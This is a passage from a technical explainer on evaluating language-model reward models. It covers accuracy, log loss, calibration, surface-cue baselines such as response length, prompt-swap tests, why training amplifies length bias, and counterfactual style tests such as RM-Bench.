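That last assumption fails if, for example, annotators and reward model both favour long answers. Let s be the share of pairs on which the label and the reward model are both wrong. Then

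observed accuracy = a − e + 2s.

If the reward model's errors are independent of the annotators' errors, s equals (1 − a)e, which is 2 per cent in the example. But s could be anything from 0 to 10 per cent, so a reward model with a true accuracy of 90 per cent could score anywhere from 70 to 90 per cent. In the worst case, the ranking of two reward models reverses. Suppose the annotators chose a long, worse answer in 20 per cent of the pairs and were right in the rest. A reward model that makes exactly the same mistakes scores 100 per cent, while one that is always right scores 80 per cent. Agreement between annotators can't reveal the problem, because people who share a bias agree more often.

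### Accuracy as a correlation

Researchers sometimes report how closely a reward model's scores correlate with quality ratings, and it helps to be able to convert between the two measures. Take two responses in random order and consider two differences between them, one in true quality and one in reward. If these are jointly normal with mean zero and correlation ρ,

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π.

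Accuracy is the probability that the two differences have the same sign. After rescaling, the differences are the projections of a random point onto two axes that meet at an angle of arccos(ρ). The point is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. The signs disagree only when it falls in one of two opposite wedges, each arccos(ρ) wide. Together the wedges cover arccos(ρ)/π of the circle, so the accuracy is 1 − arccos(ρ)/π.

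| Correlation ρ | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 66.7% |
| 0.64 | 72% |
| 0.8 | 79.5% |
| 0.95 | 90% |
| 0.99 | 95.5% |

An accuracy of 72 per cent corresponds to a correlation of 0.64, so the reward differences account for only about 41 per cent (0.64 squared) of the variance in the quality differences. The conversion is only approximate for real data, and it fails badly when a test set leaves out pairs of similar quality, because that raises the accuracy without changing the reward model.

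### Margins, log loss, calibration and area under the curve

Accuracy uses only the sign of each margin. A plot of the margins also shows how many are close to zero, where a small change in wording might reverse the reward model's ranking. The average margin is less useful, because a few large values can dominate it. For example, margins of +10, −1 and −1 average 2.7, but the accuracy is one in three. Average margins also aren't comparable between reward models whose training put their scores on different scales.

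Log loss is the training loss computed on held-out pairs, and it penalises confident mistakes. A reward model that gives every pair a margin of zero has a log loss of 0.69. If another model gets 75 per cent of pairs right with a margin of 5 and the rest wrong with a margin of −5, its log loss is 1.26, which is worse than that of the zero-margin model. Shrinking all its margins to a magnitude of 1.1 cuts the log loss to 0.56 without changing the accuracy.

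Expected calibration error measures this kind of overconfidence. To compute it, predictions are sorted into bins by predicted probability, and the gaps between predicted probability and observed frequency are averaged across bins, weighted by bin size. A margin of 5 implies a 99.3 per cent chance that the higher-scoring response is the chosen one, but the model above is right only 75 per cent of the time, so its expected calibration error is about 24 points. *RewardUQ* enters each pair in both orders because the observed frequency would be 100 per cent in every bin if the chosen response always came first.

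For reward models that give a range for each score, *RewardUQ* also counts confident errors, which are pairs where the rejected response scores higher and the two ranges don't overlap.

The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, is the probability that a randomly picked good response outscores a randomly picked bad one, with ties counting half. If the two can come from different prompts, the AUC also depends on the arbitrary zero of each prompt's scores. If the good and bad responses score 5 and 4 on one prompt and 1 and 0 on another, the accuracy is 100 per cent, but the AUC is 0.75 because the good response with a score of 1 ranks below the bad one with a score of 4. Frick and colleagues reduce this problem by rescaling the 32 scores for each prompt to run from 0 to 1 before computing the AUC.

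A higher AUC, like a higher accuracy, may reflect a cue that the labels reward. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, trained ten language models on a public set of human preferences, and all had an AUC below 0.74. When they added each response's length, a toxicity score, a marker for refusals and a measure of similarity to the prompt, the best AUC rose to 0.84. These inputs may have helped predict people's choices because they capture quality or because they capture the annotators' habits.

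Frick and colleagues also use reward models to rank the 20 language models that wrote the responses. The reward model Athene-RM-70B matched 66.6 per cent of individual human votes, but its ranking correlated at 0.93 with the human ranking. Errors on single votes partly cancel over hundreds of comparisons, as long as they don't consistently favour the same language models.

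## Measuring how much of the score surface cues alone can earn

Suppose a reward model has an accuracy of 72 per cent on a test set, and a rule that always picks the longer response gets 65 per cent of the same pairs right. The model beats that rule by only 7 points, compared with 22 points over chance. A developer can use an existing test set to measure how much of the accuracy surface cues alone could produce, by scoring rules that use only a cue, removing the prompt, and splitting the pairs by which response the cue favours.

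### Rules that see only the cue

The simplest baseline picks the longer response in every pair. Its accuracy is the share of pairs in which the preferred response is longer, counting ties in length as half. If this is below 50 per cent, picking the shorter response is the stronger baseline.

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) did this for three preference datasets and also trained reward models on them. Accuracies are in per cent.

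| Dataset | Content | Source of the labels | Longer-response rule | Trained reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Long answers to open questions | Human annotators | 55.7 | 61.5 |
| Stack | Technical questions and answers | Upvotes | 59.6 | 70 |
| RLCD | Conversations | Instructions to write a better or worse reply | 63.1 | 80 |

On WebGPT, the trained reward model, which has 7 billion parameters, beat chance by 11.5 points. The length rule, which only counts words, beat chance by 5.7 points, about half as much. On the other two datasets, the rule's margin over chance was a little less than half the reward model's. A reward model and the rule can be right about different pairs, so these results don't mean that half of the reward models' success came from length.

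Recent figures vary widely. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) report that the chosen response is longer in 58 per cent of pairs in a test split of Anthropic's HH data, a collection of human preferences that researchers still use. Oprea and Bâra found that length, sentiment and politeness were each only modestly related to people's choices in the same collection.

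*Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) predicts preferences from a language model's internal activity. In that paper, the length rule was about 52 per cent accurate, slightly better than chance. An earlier version found that rejected replies were longer on average in 500 pairs, but the full test split shows a slight tendency in the opposite direction. An accuracy near 50 per cent on 500 pairs has a margin of error of more than four percentage points, so a sample that small can easily give the wrong direction for a weak cue.

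Labels from a reward model can also favour length. In *PIKA* (2025), a reward model chose among five responses to each of 5,000 prompts and picked the longest for 30.8 per cent of prompts, compared with 20 per cent expected by chance. The correlation between length and reward was 0.31, which the paper calls mild. If the correlation is similar within each prompt, the conversion given earlier puts the length rule's accuracy at about 60 per cent on random pairs, as high as on Stack.

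The most extreme case is *JudgmentBench* (2026), which compares outputs generated to differ in quality. The output meant to be better was the longer one in 99.3 per cent of comparisons, but people preferred it in only 66.9 per cent. Always choosing the longer output would therefore have scored more than 30 points higher than the human judges.

A single figure for a whole dataset can hide differences between prompts. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) fitted a statistical model to people's choices and estimated that a response one standard deviation longer than its rival wins 60 per cent of the time on some prompts and 66 per cent on others. The length rule's accuracy is therefore worth computing separately for each domain.

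To cover several cues at once, a developer can count surface features in each response, such as words, bullet points, headers and apologies, and fit a small classifier to the differences. If f(A) and f(B) are the two lists of counts and w is a list of weights,

P(A preferred to B) = σ(w · (f(A) − f(B))).

This classifier is again a Bradley–Terry model, with a reward computed only from the counts. The pairs used to fit it should come from different prompts than the test pairs. If they come from the training data of the reward model being evaluated, the classifier's test accuracy shows how accurate a reward model could have become by learning only surface cues from that data. If they come from the same source as the test pairs, it shows how well the counts predict the test labels, regardless of what a reward model could have learned from the training data.

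### Searching for cues automatically

A classifier of this kind covers only the features that someone thought to count. *UNMASK* instead had a language model propose features. The model read examples without their labels and wrote each pattern it found as a line of code, such as a test for more than three bullet points. The researchers then kept the patterns that predicted the label in both of two parts of the data, after correcting for the number of patterns tried. They ran this search on each domain of RewardBench 2.

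| Domain | Predictive features found | Example | How often the feature marks that kind of response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | 163 | More than 300 words | Rejected, 82% |
| Safety | 61 | A refusal phrase after a prompt about personal information | Chosen, 100% |
| Maths | 4 | An offer to help solve the problem step by step | Chosen, 86% |
| Factuality | 3 | Markdown section headers | Chosen, 47% |
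| Ties | 195 | A response much longer than the prompt | Rejected, 84% |
| Precise instruction following | 0 | None of 95 candidates | – |

Outside Ties, only one response in four is correct, so responses with a feature unrelated to quality would be rejected about 75 per cent of the time and chosen about 25 per cent. Headers in Factuality are therefore a better cue than 47 per cent suggests, since responses that have them are correct almost twice as often as average. In Focus, the 82 per cent rejection rate for long responses is only slightly above the baseline, apparently because most responses there are long. However, the odds of rejection were 6.39 times as high for responses over 300 words as for the rest, which implies that the shorter ones were correct about 58 per cent of the time and the longer ones 18 per cent.

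In most preference data, longer responses tend to be preferred, but in Focus, shorter ones are. A reward model that has learned to favour length therefore loses points on Focus, while one that penalises length gains some even without detecting which response stays on the question.

Some of the features are not superficial. One pattern in Ties was the name of a Harry Potter house, presumably because a question asked for one. The search finds any feature that predicts the label, so a person still has to decide whether each one is a superficial cue or the answer itself.

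*UNMASK* found no surface cues for precise instruction following, which is encouraging and may be because a single model wrote all four responses to each prompt. But weak cues are hard to detect with only 160 prompts, and *UNMASK* notes that its short lines of code can't express cues such as topic or overall style. It also didn't test any reward models on RewardBench 2, so its results describe the benchmark and not the models that people evaluate with it.

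### Removing or swapping the prompt

A different baseline uses the whole response but not the prompt. The idea comes from natural language inference, a task in which a model must decide whether one sentence, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. In 2018, Poliak and colleagues showed that classifiers trained only on hypotheses could do much better than chance on several datasets, even though the right answer depends on the premise. One reason was that the wording of the hypotheses gave clues to the answer. In MNLI, a standard dataset for the task, *UNMASK* found that 53 per cent of hypotheses with a negation word such as "not" or "never" were contradictions, when a third would be expected.

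There are two ways to test how much the prompt matters in preference pairs. One is to train a new reward model on the responses alone, which measures how well they predict the labels without the prompt. The other is to blank out or swap the prompt given to an existing reward model, which measures how much that model's ranking depends on it.

A high score without the prompt is weaker evidence of reliance on surface cues here than in natural language inference, because a response often reveals the question. Someone who saw only the three rice answers could infer the question and still pick A. Replacing the prompt with an unrelated one is a stricter test. If the question becomes "How do I prune a rose?", all three answers are equally useless, so a reward model that still puts C first by the same margin must be scoring something other than how well C answers the question.

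Few tests of this kind on preference pairs have been published. The most direct evidence comes from maths. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) measured best-of-N results when reward models scored sampled solutions paired with the right question, no question, or a question from another problem. The table shows the percentage of problems solved, averaged over four maths benchmarks.

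| Reward model | N | No reward model | Right question | No question | Wrong question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5 billion parameters | 16 | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
| Skywork, 7 billion | 16 | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 64.7 |
| Llama, scores whole solutions | 8 | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Llama, scores step by step | 8 | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly judge whether a solution is coherent, and that understanding the problem matters less than people assume. Removing the question did have little effect. For the first Llama model, it removed 3.0 of the 10.4 points the reward model had added. But a worked solution usually repeats the problem's numbers and its goal, so removing the question may remove little information. Giving the models the wrong question eliminated the whole gain for both Llama models and most of it for the larger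 Skywork model, which could not happen if these models ignored the question. The smaller Skywork model is the least informative case because it had added only 2.1 points.

*Poolwise* (2026) also found that reward models react strongly to the prompt, this time on HelpSteer2, a dataset of rated chat responses. It scored each response under its own prompt, another prompt and a generic one. The match between a response and its prompt affected the score 4 to 18 times as much as the choice of response did.

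That is good evidence that reward models' scores depend on the prompt, but weaker evidence that the prompt affects which of two responses scores higher. Both responses in a pair normally match the prompt, so the bonus for matching it largely cancels out of the margin between their scores. In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a decoder to reconstruct a representation of the prompt from the response. On 300 preference pairs, the chosen response gave the better reconstruction only about half the time, so being on topic did not distinguish it from the rejected one.

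In *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) split the reward into a part that depends only on the response and a part that also depends on the prompt. They note that ordinary Bradley–Terry training can widen the margin through the response-only part alone.

A test set can also be built so that a model that ignores the prompt scores no better than chance. *RMGAP* (2026) starts with responses in different styles and writes a prompt to suit each one. In one example, the responses define armed robbery. One prompt asks for a precise legal definition, which suits a terse, formal response, and another asks for a definition for a teenagers' safety workshop, which suits a chatty one. A rule that always prefers the chatty response is right for one prompt and wrong for the other, so it scores 50 per cent. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, one of the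 stronger reward models on RewardBench 2, averaged 70.0 per cent, and an older Skywork model averaged 64.7.

A related test leaves out part of the response. *Shallow Preference Signals* (2025) trained reward models on the first 50 or 40 per cent of each response's tokens, and the models' accuracy on RewardBench barely changed. Even with a quarter of each response, the loss was small. This may be because the opening reveals the response's quality, or because it reveals its tone. Length could also contribute, because cutting both responses by the same proportion leaves the longer one longer.

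### Splitting accuracy by cue

The third check uses the reward model's ordinary results and sorts the pairs into two groups. In cue-agreeing pairs the cue points to the chosen response, and in cue-opposing pairs it points to the rejected one. If q is the share of cue-agreeing pairs,

accuracy = q × (accuracy on cue-agreeing pairs) + (1 − q) × (accuracy on cue-opposing pairs).

Suppose the chosen response is longer in 65 per cent of the pairs. Reward model X gets 85 per cent of those pairs right and 45 per cent of the rest, so its accuracy is 0.65 × 85 + 0.35 × 45 = 71 per cent. Reward model Y gets 71 per cent right in both groups. Both models score six points above a rule that always picks the longer response, but their scores would differ on a test set where the chosen response is longer more or less often.

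| Pairs in which the chosen response is longer | Accuracy of X | Accuracy of Y |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 77% | 71% |
| 65% | 71% | 71% |
| 50% | 65% | 71% |
| 35% | 59% | 71% |

Zhao and colleagues report this split for two standard reward models on the HH data.

| Reward model built on | All pairs | Chosen response longer | Rejected response longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1% | 80.7% | 56.9% |
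| Gemma2-9B | 66.4% | 80.9% | 47.6% |

When the rejected response was longer, the Gemma model's accuracy was 47.6 per cent, slightly below chance. The same figures give the share of pairs in which each model picked the longer response. For Gemma this is 0.58 × 80.9 + 0.42 × (100 − 47.6), or about 69 per cent, and for Qwen it is about 65 per cent. Both reward models therefore picked the longer response more often than the annotators, who did so in 58 per cent of pairs.

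Zhao and colleagues then retrained the Qwen model to weaken its dependence on length. Its accuracy became 73.6 per cent on the first group and 65.7 per cent on the second. The overall accuracy, which fell only from 70.1 to 69.8 per cent, does not show these changes.

But equal accuracy in both groups is not always the right target. Suppose the longer response is better in half of all pairs. Annotators wrongly choose the longer response in 30 per cent of the pairs where the shorter one is better, and label all other pairs correctly. The chosen response is then longer in 65 per cent of pairs. A perfect reward model would match all the labels in the cue-opposing group but only 77 per cent in the cue-agreeing group, which contains all the wrong labels.

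A gap can also appear when the reward model isn't using a shortcut. If longer answers are often better because they contain more useful advice, as A does in the rice example, the cue-agreeing group may contain more of the easy pairs. A reader who ignored length would then still do better on that group. Comparing pairs with similar differences in quality would help, but few datasets record how much better the chosen response is.

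The cue-opposing group is also smaller, so its accuracy is less certain. In a test set of 1,000 pairs with 350 in that group, an accuracy of 45 per cent has a standard error of 2.7 points. Only about seven in every thousand comparisons in *JudgmentBench* oppose the cue, which is too few for the split to be useful. *JudgmentBench* instead regenerated weaker outputs at greater length and asked annotators to judge the pairs again.

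Margins can add detail to the split. Singhal and colleagues tracked the margin of each training pair over several epochs and grouped the pairs by their average. Most margins stayed near zero. When a reward model strongly preferred one response, that response was usually the longer one, even if it was the rejected one. This pattern in the models' most confident mistakes is better evidence of a shortcut than the length rule's accuracy alone.

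### A cue in the data may not be a cue in the model

If a cue-only rule scores well, a reward model could have earned points from the cue, but it may not have. Srikanth and Rudinger made this point about natural language inference in the title of their 2022 paper, "Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't".

*UNMASK* gives examples from text classifiers. The researchers found ten predictive features in MNLI, edited each one out of a sample of sentence pairs while trying to keep the correct label the same, and measured how much the predictions of two trained models, BERT and RoBERTa, changed. BERT depended on nine of the features and RoBERTa on six, although both were trained on the same data. The feature with the highest odds ratio, 10.01, had no clear effect on either model, but this result is weak because only 27 edited pairs were usable.

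In the same experiment on film reviews, words such as "excellent" and "terrible" predicted the label well, but surprisingly, removing them barely changed BERT's predictions for any of the 13 features tested, presumably because the rest of the review still made the opinion clear.

A cue-only rule's low accuracy doesn't show that a reward model ignores those cues, either. In *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, the best predictor of its type beat a regression on length and similar features by 8.6 points, so length can't explain most of its success. According to the paper, this comparison doesn't measure how much the predictor relies on length in other ways. For example, a reward model could favour long answers on factual questions and short ones in casual chat, and the two effects would cancel in an average over the whole test set.

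## Why training teaches the cue

A reward model can learn to favour length even when every label is correct, if length is easier to measure than quality.

### An example with two measurements

In a simplified example, a reward model compares pairs of responses in random order. The true difference in quality between the two, q, has a variance of 1, and the label always names the better response. The model observes q plus random noise with variance s. It also observes the exact difference in length, scaled to have a variance of 1. The length difference has correlation ρ with q, but length doesn't affect quality, so padding a response would not improve it.

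The model's margin is a weighted sum of the two measurements, a × quality measurement + b × length. The weights that predict q with the smallest squared error leave an error uncorrelated with both measurements, which requires

a(1 + s) + bρ = 1 and aρ + b = ρ.

Solving these gives

a = (1 − ρ²)/(1 + s − ρ²) and b = sρ/(1 + s − ρ²).

With s = 1 and ρ = 0.3, the weight on the quality measurement is 0.476 and the weight on length is 0.157. If all the measurements are jointly normal, the earlier conversion from correlation to accuracy gives 75.0 per cent for a reward model that ignores length and 75.8 per cent for one that uses it. A developer who compares the two on held-out pairs will choose the one that uses length.

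| Noise s | Weight on quality measurement | Weight on length | Accuracy without length | Accuracy with length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 0.784 | 0.065 | 85.2% | 85.4% |
| 1 | 0.476 | 0.157 | 75.0% | 75.8% |
| 4 | 0.185 | 0.244 | 64.8% | 67.0% |

When the model measures quality exactly, length adds nothing and its weight is zero. The noisier the quality measurement, the more length helps.

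The small gain at s = 1 is the net result of two larger changes. Using length raises accuracy from 76.6 to 83.0 per cent on pairs where the better response is longer, and lowers it from 72.6 to 65.1 per cent on the rest. The model that uses length would be 74.2 per cent accurate if length stopped correlating with quality, and 72.6 per cent accurate if the correlation reversed. The model that ignores length would stay at 75.0 per cent in both cases.

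The example also shows why reward models tend to favour length more than their labels do. The better response is longer in 59.7 per cent of these pairs, but the model that uses length picks the longer one in 63.6 per cent. In general, if the reward's correlation with quality is R, its correlation with length is ρ/R. This is larger than ρ, the correlation between quality and length, because R is less than 1.

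*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) describes reward models as amplifying a mild imbalance in the data, and cites measurements by Singhal and colleagues. Across eight responses to the same prompt, reward correlated with length at 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD. The accuracies given earlier for the length rule and the trained reward models imply a ρ/R of about 0.50 on all three datasets. Good prediction from noisy measurements would therefore explain most of the correlation on Stack, but less of it on the other two. The comparison is rough because the correlations come from newly generated responses rather than the test pairs.

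This account simplifies Bradley–Terry training, which minimises a different loss, learns from labels rather than from q, and requires the reward model to learn its own measurements from the text. But the assumption that quality is harder to measure than length is realistic. In maths, for example, correctness has to be checked, and reward models rely instead on how detailed a solution is, according to *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*. Surface features may also be available before reward training begins. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* that the language model underneath a reward model may already encode signals unrelated to the preference, which the scoring layer can then use.

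The problem also occurs outside language models. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied agents trained from preferences and found that irrelevant features, noisy preferences and an incomplete view of the situation could each make the learned reward worse. An incomplete view has much the same role as s here.

### How the weight on a cue develops

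Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, analyse how training produces such weights. Their theory assumes that margins stay small and covers direct preference optimisation with a fixed set of features, where the loss has the same form as in Bradley–Terry training.

Every margin starts at zero, so every pair counts equally in the first update. That update changes each weight in proportion to the average difference between chosen and rejected responses on that feature. In the example, chosen responses are on average 0.80 higher on the quality measurement and 0.24 standard deviations longer. Length therefore gains weight in the first update, even if s is zero. In that case later updates remove the weight, but a run that stops early could keep some of it.

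When the updates balance out, the weights are proportional to those in the example. Moya and colleagues split the weight on a cue into two terms, which here are

(1 + s)ρ/(1 + s − ρ²) − ρ/(1 + s − ρ²).

The first term, called mean bias, arises because chosen responses are longer on average. The second, correlation leakage, arises because length correlates with the quality measurement, which already accounts for part of what length predicts. With s = 1, the terms are 0.314 and 0.157, and subtracting the second from the first leaves a weight on length of 0.157. If chosen responses are on average no longer than rejected ones, but length correlates positively with the quality measurement, leakage alone is enough to make the weight on length negative.

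Their theorem states that a cue with either property gets a nonzero weight unless the terms cancel exactly, which they treat as a negligible exception. But in the example the terms cancel whenever s = 0, that is, whenever correct labels depend only on something the model can measure exactly. *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a post about the paper by its authors, says that training puts weight on how good a response looks even if the labels perfectly match how good it is. That claim seems too strong for a model that can measure quality exactly, though few reward models can.

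Training records from real reward models also show the influence of length. Most of the margins that Singhal and colleagues tracked stayed near zero. The share of pairs in which the chosen response was longer rose almost in proportion to the average margin and was lowest where the model was confidently wrong. This pattern was clearest on WebGPT.

Several epochs of training did not correct the pairs that the model got confidently wrong, even though these pairs have the largest effect on each Bradley–Terry update. The model may have found nothing else in the text that explained those labels, or some of the labels may have been wrong.

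Singhal and colleagues suspected that the model was learning to rely on length from a small set of easy pairs that length alone could judge correctly. To test this, they retrained on about half of each dataset, keeping pairs on which the first model's predictions had been uncertain. The correlation between length and reward fell from 0.55 to 0.31 on Stack, but only from 0.72 to 0.67 on WebGPT and from 0.67 to 0.57 on RLCD. Accuracy also fell on all three, by more than 10 points on Stack. Easy pairs therefore seem to be only part of the explanation.

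In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) studied when a reward model comes to depend on surface features. They rewrote chosen responses by simple rules to neutralise features such as formatting and verbosity, measured how much each rewrite changed the margin, and gave less weight in training to pairs with large changes. The table shows accuracy on RM-Bench, whose hard pairs put the wrong answer in the longer or more heavily formatted style.

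| When the changes were measured | All pairs | Hard pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Never (ordinary training) | 69.0% | 41.3% |
| Once, before training | 66.4% | 38.5% |
| Once, after a short warm-up | 67.7% | 40.2% |
| Throughout training | 73.1% | 50.0% |

They conclude that the model comes to rely on surface features during training, so measurements made beforehand identify the wrong pairs. The poor result from measuring before training is weak evidence for this, because an untrained scoring layer gives more or less arbitrary scores. The gain from repeated measurement is stronger evidence, because it suggests that the model relies on surface features for different pairs as training goes on. The experiment used only one starting model, Qwen3-4B.

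### Where the correlation comes from

Length or formatting can correlate with which response was chosen because annotators prefer a certain style, because better models happen to write that way, or because of how the pairs were produced. These causes can produce the same correlation in the data, but the effect of a better reward model or a new test set depends on the cause.

If annotators do like length, and choose the response with the higher value of q + 0.1 × length, the best weight on length in the example rises by 0.1, from 0.157 to 0.257. Even if the reward model could measure quality exactly, the weight would fall only to 0.1, because the labels now depend partly on length. The extra weight also raises accuracy on held-out pairs from the same annotators.

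*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people share reward models' preferences by rewriting responses to exaggerate length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user or vagueness, one at a time. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. Averaged over the five features, the amount of the feature correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and at +0.36 with those of a strong reward model. Reward models came closest to the human majority on lists, disagreeing in about 15 per cent of pairs. They disagreed more than half the time on jargon and vagueness. Human preferences therefore seem to explain part of reward models' preference for lists, but their preference for jargon needs another explanation.

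Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for such an imbalance in the Skywork preference data, on which all four of their reward models had been trained. When only one response in a pair had list formatting, that response was chosen 65.5 per cent of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4 per cent. They describe these as human choices, but the reward model ArmoRM labelled most of the Skywork pairs. The imbalance may therefore partly reflect ArmoRM's biases, which the labels would then have passed on to the four reward models.

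A correlation can also arise when nobody cares about the cue. Suppose a strong model writes 300-word answers and gets 80 per cent of questions right, while a weak one writes 100-word answers and gets 50 per cent right. A developer pairs their answers, keeps the pairs in which exactly one is right, and labels them all correctly. If the models' errors are independent, only the strong model is right on 0.8 × 0.5 = 40 per cent of questions and only the weak one on 0.2 × 0.5 = 10 per cent, so the longer answer is chosen in four out of five of the pairs kept. This is the situation in the linear example, and a reward model that measures correctness better will need length less. The correlation disappears if both answers come from one model that writes right and wrong answers at the same length.

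In other datasets the correlation comes from how the pairs were produced. In RLCD, a language model wrote both responses under different instructions, for example with a request to be unhelpful added for the rejected response. The labels record which instruction the model received, not anyone's judgment of the responses, so anything that the instruction changes, including length, can predict them. Singhal and colleagues' reward model was most accurate on this dataset, perhaps only because the instructions created obvious differences between the responses. Those differences may go beyond length, because balancing the lengths in RLCD lowered the correlation between length and reward only from 0.67 to 0.62, whereas balancing removed nearly all of the correlation on the other two datasets.

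Many datasets mix these causes. The upvotes that label the Stack pairs, for example, could reflect readers' tastes as well as the quality of the answers. A random split keeps every cause in the test set. Held-out pairs written by other models or produced by another method can expose a correlation that came from the original writers or method, but not a taste that the new annotators share with the old ones.

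### Why more data of the same kind does not help

The best weight on length in the example depends on s and ρ, not on the number of training pairs. A least-squares fit to 100 pairs would usually give a weight between 0.02 and 0.30, while a fit to 10,000 pairs would usually give one between 0.14 and 0.17. More data therefore makes the model less likely to ignore length by chance.

Moya and colleagues make the same point by dividing a trained model's shortfall on new data into two parts. One is estimation error, which comes from having a finite sample and shrinks as the sample grows. The other is the gap between the best weights for the training data and the best weights for the new data, and it stays the same however many training pairs there are.

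They tested this on a small neural network with simulated preferences. When they reversed the correlation between the cue and quality, accuracy stayed at about 25 per cent as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. The design strongly favoured the cue, since its noise had a scale of 0.15, compared with 1.0 for the quality features.

A test with a language model gave a milder result. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to choose between hotels described by useful facts, such as price and distance, and irrelevant ones, such as the size of the lobby. In training, the irrelevant facts had a 0.99 correlation with a hotel's true value. The model was 92 per cent accurate on held-out pairs of the same kind, 74 per cent when the researchers removed the correlation, and 64 per cent when they reversed it. Few cues in real preference data are nearly as reliable, so these drops are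 probably larger than a typical reward model would show.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) adds that surface features often carry some information about quality. Using them is therefore not an error that the training data could correct.

The argument depends on the model's measurements being fixed, but a real reward model learns its features and might learn to measure quality better from more pairs. That would lower s and reduce the weight on any cue that only correlates with quality. The flat result for the small network is evidence against this, but only in one artificial setting.

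Large datasets can help when developers also change what is in them. Wang and colleagues point to the Skywork-Reward-V2 models, which resist length and formatting cues unusually well. The models' developers used 26 million preference pairs, selected from a pool of 40 million with the help of people and language models. Selecting pairs this way, balancing lengths, or adding pairs of equally good responses with random labels can weaken the correlation between a cue and the preference labels. But the Skywork data were both larger and more carefully chosen than earlier sets, so the result doesn't show how much size contributed.

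## Testing with the surface changed and the content fixed

When a reward model is more accurate on pairs where a superficial cue favors the preferred response, existing data rarely show whether it relies on the cue. A counterfactual rewrite tests this more directly. The tester changes one surface feature of a response, keeps the content as constant as possible, and scores both versions with the same reward model. If only that feature changed, the difference in score is the feature's effect.

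### Building the test

The feature needs a precise definition, because the instruction given to the rewriter determines what changes. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) points out that telling a language model to make a response more helpful is different from telling it to do so by adding relevant information. A short program can make simple edits, such as removing Markdown symbols (the characters that mark headers, bold text and lists). Changing tone or length usually requires a language model instructed to leave everything else unchanged.

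The tester then has to check that the content is unchanged. Unit tests can check this for code, and comparing final answers can partly check it for maths. For prose, a person or a second language model has to read both versions. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) also screens some of its edits by converting both texts to vectors and requiring a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. This catches garbled text but can miss a one-word change that makes a true sentence false, because the similarity can stay high.

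These tests measure the average change in reward and the share of pairs in which the ranking flips. The average change is usually divided by the standard deviation of the model's scores so that reward models with different scales can be compared. Suppose someone turns response A, the good advice on freezing rice, into a bulleted list without changing its words, and its score rises from 2.1 to 2.9. The padded response C scored 2.6, so A's margin over it goes from −0.5 to +0.3, and the reward model now ranks the pair correctly, but only because of the bullets.

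An edit can change many of a reward model's rankings but barely change its accuracy, because pairs that become wrong are offset by pairs that become right. If the model ranks 80 of 100 pairs correctly, and the edit makes 10 of those wrong and 8 of the other 20 right, accuracy falls by only 2 points although 18 rankings changed.

The tester can edit both responses in a pair or only one. Editing both in the same way is safer when the edit might make a response slightly worse, since the better response should still score higher. Editing only one shows whether the surface feature can outweigh a difference in content.

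### RM-Bench

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known test of this kind. It illustrates the problem with three one-sentence explanations of Schrödinger's cat. The reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave a score of 4.48 to a correct explanation, which says that the cat illustrates quantum superposition. It gave 4.47 to the same sentence with "entanglement" in place of "superposition", which is wrong. Adding a vague clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong sentence raised its score to 4.66.

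RM-Bench has 1,327 prompts: 529 in maths, 441 in safety, 228 in coding and 129 in chat. Each comes with a correct and an incorrect response. For maths and coding, the researchers sampled GPT-4o repeatedly until they had one of each. For chat, they had GPT-4o insert factual errors into its own correct answers, and human annotators checked the results. GPT-4o therefore wrote both responses in these three domains, but in safety an uncensored Llama model wrote the harmful responses that a reward model should reject.

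GPT-4o tends to write detailed answers with Markdown, so the researchers used these as the first style. They had GPT-4o remove the Markdown to make a detailed plain-text version, then summarise that to make a concise one. Pairing each of the three correct versions with each of the three incorrect ones gives nine comparisons per prompt, or 11,943 in all. The accuracies form a table like this one, which uses invented numbers.

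| | Incorrect: concise | Incorrect: detailed | Incorrect: detailed, Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct: concise** | 74% | 48% | 37% |
| **Correct: detailed** | 90% | 72% | 53% |
| **Correct: detailed, Markdown** | 94% | 86% | 70% |

Normal accuracy is the average of the diagonal, where both responses have the same style, which gives (74 + 72 + 70)/3 = 72 per cent. Easy accuracy is the average of the three cells below the diagonal, where the correct response has the more elaborate style, or (90 + 94 + 86)/3 = 90 per cent. Hard accuracy is the average of the three cells above the diagonal, where the incorrect response has the more elaborate style, or (48 + 37 + 53)/3 = 46 per cent. Easy and Hard pairs are therefore cue-agreeing and cue-opposing pairs constructed from the same underlying answers. The average over all nine cells is 69.3 per cent.

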